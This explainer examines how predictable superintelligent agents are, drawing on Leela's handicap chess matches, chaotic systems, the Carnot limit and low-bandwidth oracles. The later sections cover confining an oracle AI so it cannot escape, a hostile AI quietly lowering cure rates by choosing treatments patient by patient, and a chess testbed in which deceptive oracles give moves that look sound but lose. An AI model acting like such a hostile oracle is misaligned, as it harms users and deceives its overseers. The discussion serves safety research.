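A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence* objected that coins also have this property. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but 100 tosses have a 96 percent chance of giving between 40 and 60 heads, and a coin has no goal. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Belief in Intelligence* answered this kind of objection with the example of a pinball machine. Someone who knows the probability of each bounce can calculate that the ball will reach the bottom. But the probabilities of Kasparov's individual moves are not enough to predict his win, as the RandomBlue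 example shows. The forecaster also has to know that Kasparov chooses his moves to win.

People can sometimes predict part of an outcome without knowing the agent's goal. Arbital gives the example of finding a huge alien machine that contains superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently from one place to another, without knowing what the electricity is for, because efficient energy transport is useful for many goals. If an agent's past actions all led to the same kind of result, we might also expect its future actions to do so.

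### Chess with missing pieces

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the stronger claim that as AIs get smarter, it becomes harder to predict exactly what they will do but easier to predict that they will reach their goal. Its example is a game against the chess engine Stockfish in which both sides start with the same pieces.

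Games in which the engine starts without some of its pieces are a better test. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* makes a forecast for such a game, based on Elo ratings. These ratings predict a player's average score, counting a draw as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. In the forecast, AlphaZero is rated about 3500 and a pawn is worth about 200 points, so losing a queen would reduce AlphaZero's rating to about 1500. A grandmaster rated 2500 should then score 99.7 percent against it.

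Nobody has tested this on AlphaZero, but people have since played many such games against Leela, an open-source engine based on similar ideas. Several people working independently of the regular Leela project trained versions of it for these handicaps. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these versions on his home computers, has published many of the results. The main results for individual opponents come from Kaufman's *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), and from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The Vietnamese newspaper VnExpress reported the match against Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, in *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*.

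| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Opponent's time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 3.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |
| Queen | Hikaru Nakamura | bullet (very fast) | drawn match |

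Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, scored two points out of 16 at knight odds. Other players in the world's top 50 had done worse overall against the same version, scoring 4 percent in 80 games without a win. The Spectator's *Man and machine* also reports the 14–2 score.

In the queen-for-knight games, Leela gave up its queen and the opponent gave up a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Several grandmasters and many international masters (the title below grandmaster) tried, and only Xiong succeeded. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, and players often failed to win endgames when still a piece ahead.

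A forecaster who relied on the usual piece values would have mispredicted many of these results. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a player now needs to be close to international master strength to break even in blitz when Leela plays without a queen. That is a rating of about 2400, not the 1500 originally forecast. However, AlphaZero had no special training for handicaps, and the forecast may have been meant for slow games.

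### More time for the human

The Jerusalem tournament shows how much the time limit matters. Leela started without a rook and moved at blitz speed, while its opponents, whose ratings averaged 2166, had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move. Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five, which corresponds to a rating of 2321. In earlier blitz games with the same handicap, against grandmasters from the world's top 50, its results corresponded to a rating of 2909.

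If Leela plays blitz at a rating of 2909 when it starts without a rook, a grandmaster rated 2600 should score about 14 percent against it. Leela Chess Zero estimates that at slow time limits, the same handicap would make Leela an even match for a player rated about 2400, so the grandmaster should score about 76 percent. The engine, its goal and its missing rook are the same in both forecasts, but the longer time limit makes the grandmaster the favourite.

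These estimates are rough. Many of the players in Jerusalem were young and probably better than their ratings, and they were far weaker than the opponents in the blitz games. In the forum discussion *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Chris Whittington objected that blitz results prove little because people easily make careless mistakes. Kaufman (2026) then accepted that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games.

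Leela depends on those mistakes. A person who plays well should win with such a large advantage, so a participant in the same discussion concluded that the engine can't win, or even draw, unless the person blunders. In Jerusalem, nobody whose accuracy was below 97 percent, as measured by Stockfish, beat Leela at rook odds, and some people lost with 90 to 92 percent.

Skill at ordinary chess isn't enough to exploit those mistakes. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in handicap games, keeping up the tension matters much more than playing the best moves. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, a player rated about 1100 describes beating ordinary Stockfish at rook odds after about 50 games, by trading pieces. VnExpress reports that ordinary Leela lost 3–7 to the grandmaster David Navara at knight odds in 2024, but that a version trained for handicaps later beat another grandmaster,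 Awonder Liang, 9.5–4.5.

The training also makes some features of Leela's play predictable. Kaufman explains that the side with fewer pieces should avoid even exchanges, since being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. A spectator can therefore expect Leela to avoid trading pieces, even if they can't predict its next move.

People can misjudge even Leela's goal. Leela plays as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50 percent at the given odds, so it often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening has gone badly. In Jerusalem, the weaker players took these draws, while the stronger ones played on. Leela had a performance rating of 2417 against titled players, which was higher than its performance rating overall. Someone who assumed it always plays for a win would have expected too few draws. Against Benjamin, however, it once avoided a draw by playing a weaker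 move that kept the game going.

### When strength makes the result harder to predict

As a weaker agent improves, the outcome becomes harder to predict until the agent matches its opponent, then easier as it pulls ahead. Suppose an engine with a fixed handicap improves while its opponent stays the same. The Elo formula gives the engine an expected score of 1 percent when it performs 800 points below its opponent and 99 percent when it performs 800 points above, so the result is nearly certain in both cases. The result is hardest to predict when they perform equally well and the expected score is 50 percent.

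As the agent gets stronger, the result therefore becomes harder to predict until the two sides are about even, and easier once the agent is the favourite. At slow time limits, a game in which the engine gives a strong grandmaster knight odds seems to be close to even. Benjamin won by one point over eight games, and the Leela Chess Zero project estimates the break-even rating at about 2600.

In some positions, being stronger doesn't improve the result. A superintelligence playing tic-tac-toe against a careful child will draw. The vast majority of chess games between top engines also end in draws (Hindustan Times, *Black is OK. White has a problem*, 2026). If both players get stronger, a draw becomes the best forecast, even though each is trying to win.

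### Chaos and physical law

Some goals may be out of reach because no agent can predict enough to achieve them. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson point out that intelligence gives little advantage when a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as in tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence would be bad at it.

Their main example of a hard task is predicting a *chaotic* system, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. If an error doubles every T days, an initial error e₀ reaches a size E after

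t = T × log₂(E / e₀) days

If T is one day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would add only about ten days of useful forecasts. Heninger and Johnson write that after about ten days, weather simulations are less accurate than a guess based on past weather in the same place. They suggest that parts of human behaviour may also be unpredictable in this way, which would make people harder to manipulate.

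One commenter on the post replied that people can't predict the weather far ahead but still handle it by building roofs and carrying umbrellas. Similarly, an expert pinball player keeps the ball where they can control it and away from the more chaotic parts of the table. Another commenter suggested asking an AI for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

This reply fits the reason outcomes can be predicted at all, which is that the agent can adjust to what happens. If a water main bursts, the driver takes another road, so the burst makes the turns harder to predict but hardly affects the forecast that the passenger will reach the airport. The driver can adjust only while still controlling the car. Commenters disagreed about how far a small push could steer a chaotic system, and one argued that an agent that loses contact with the system also loses control of it.

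Physical laws limit outcomes more firmly. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that even a superintelligence would need sources of energy and that its heat engines could not exceed the Carnot limit:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

An engine that runs between 600 and 300 kelvins can turn at most half of its heat into work, whoever designs it, so people can predict this limit without knowing anything about the design.

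The same post argues that a superintelligence's inventions would look familiar, partly because AlphaZero rediscovered many human chess openings. A commenter replied that comparing tic-tac-toe, chess and go suggests a different lesson, since the strategies become less familiar as the games get richer. The Carnot limit holds either way, but it does not determine what the engine will look like or what its owner will use it for.

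### Limiting the outcome by listing the options

If an AI has only a few possible answers, people can plan for all of them. Suppose a town asks an AI whether to plant limes or maples along a street, and will follow its advice. The townspeople may not know which it will choose, or why. But they know both trees well and would be content with either, so they can predict that the street will be acceptable.

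In symbols, if L is the list of possible answers and V(a) is how good the result of answer a would be for the people asking, the result can't be worse than

min V(a) over all a in L

People can do this calculation without knowing the AI's goal, how intelligent it is or how it breaks ties. Even if the AI wants the worst result for the town, the town gets an acceptable tree. But the calculation is reliable only if the list is complete and people are right about every V(a).

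*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, applies this idea to stopping an AI from escaping. They call an oracle *low-bandwidth* if it can only choose from a list of answers that people have checked. In the most extreme version, people ask it a single question and it answers "yes" or "no". Armstrong and O'Rorke think either word is highly unlikely to lead anyone to release it.

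They also suggest allowing any message shorter than K, where K is the estimated length of the shortest message that could do harm. This lets the oracle say more, but people can no longer check every possible answer, because 26 letters and a space make about 200 trillion ten-character messages. Safety then depends on the estimate of K.

Knowing that the oracle will stay confined doesn't guarantee that its advice is good, even if it answers in one word. If a government asks whether to adopt an untried economic policy, the oracle can only answer yes or no, but people can't work out the consequences of a yes.

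### When people act on the answer

*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) points out that an oracle can influence the world only through its user. The effect of an answer therefore depends on what people do with it, which may be harder to predict than the answer itself.

Suppose savers ask an AI whether their bank will fail this week. If it says "yes", they withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it says "no", they leave their money there and the bank survives. Either answer would turn out to be true, so an AI whose only goal is to answer correctly has no reason to prefer one, even though its answer decides whether the bank survives.

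For other questions, both answers may be wrong. If the AI says the bridge will be jammed at five o'clock, drivers avoid it and it stays clear, but if the AI says the bridge will be clear, they all take it and get stuck. To know what each answer would lead to, a person has to predict how many drivers will believe it.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) raises a similar problem about an AI that helps people defend themselves. The AI's advice might give a defender enough information to sabotage the attacker, reversing their roles. Someone who judged the advice safe because it went to the defender would then be wrong about its effect.

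### When answers accumulate

When an AI can only answer yes or no, the number of possible answer sequences doubles with every question, reaching 1,048,576 after 20 questions. The questions may also depend on earlier answers, so the AI can influence what people ask next.

Knowing how well each option works on average doesn't solve this. In the medical example from Bellot and colleagues, treatment 0 cured 40 percent of patients and treatment 1 cured 60 percent. If an AI had to choose one treatment for everybody, people could be sure the cure rate would be one of these two figures. But suppose it chooses separately for each patient and, unlike the doctors, can tell which of the five kinds a patient is. It could cure 80 percent by always choosing a treatment that works when there is one, or only 20 percent by always choosing one that fails when there is one.

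The AI has the same two options in both cases. Over many patients, it can use its extra information to get results well above or below both averages. The doctors could notice a cure rate of 20 percent and stop using the AI, but only after it had harmed some patients.

Chess would allow people to study this problem safely. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes having a player take advice during a game from an oracle that is much better at chess. Some oracles would try to help the player win and others would try to make them lose, and the player wouldn't know which kind they had. Rejecting every move that immediately loses a piece wouldn't protect the player enough, because a hostile oracle could recommend moves that look sound but weaken the player's position ten moves later.
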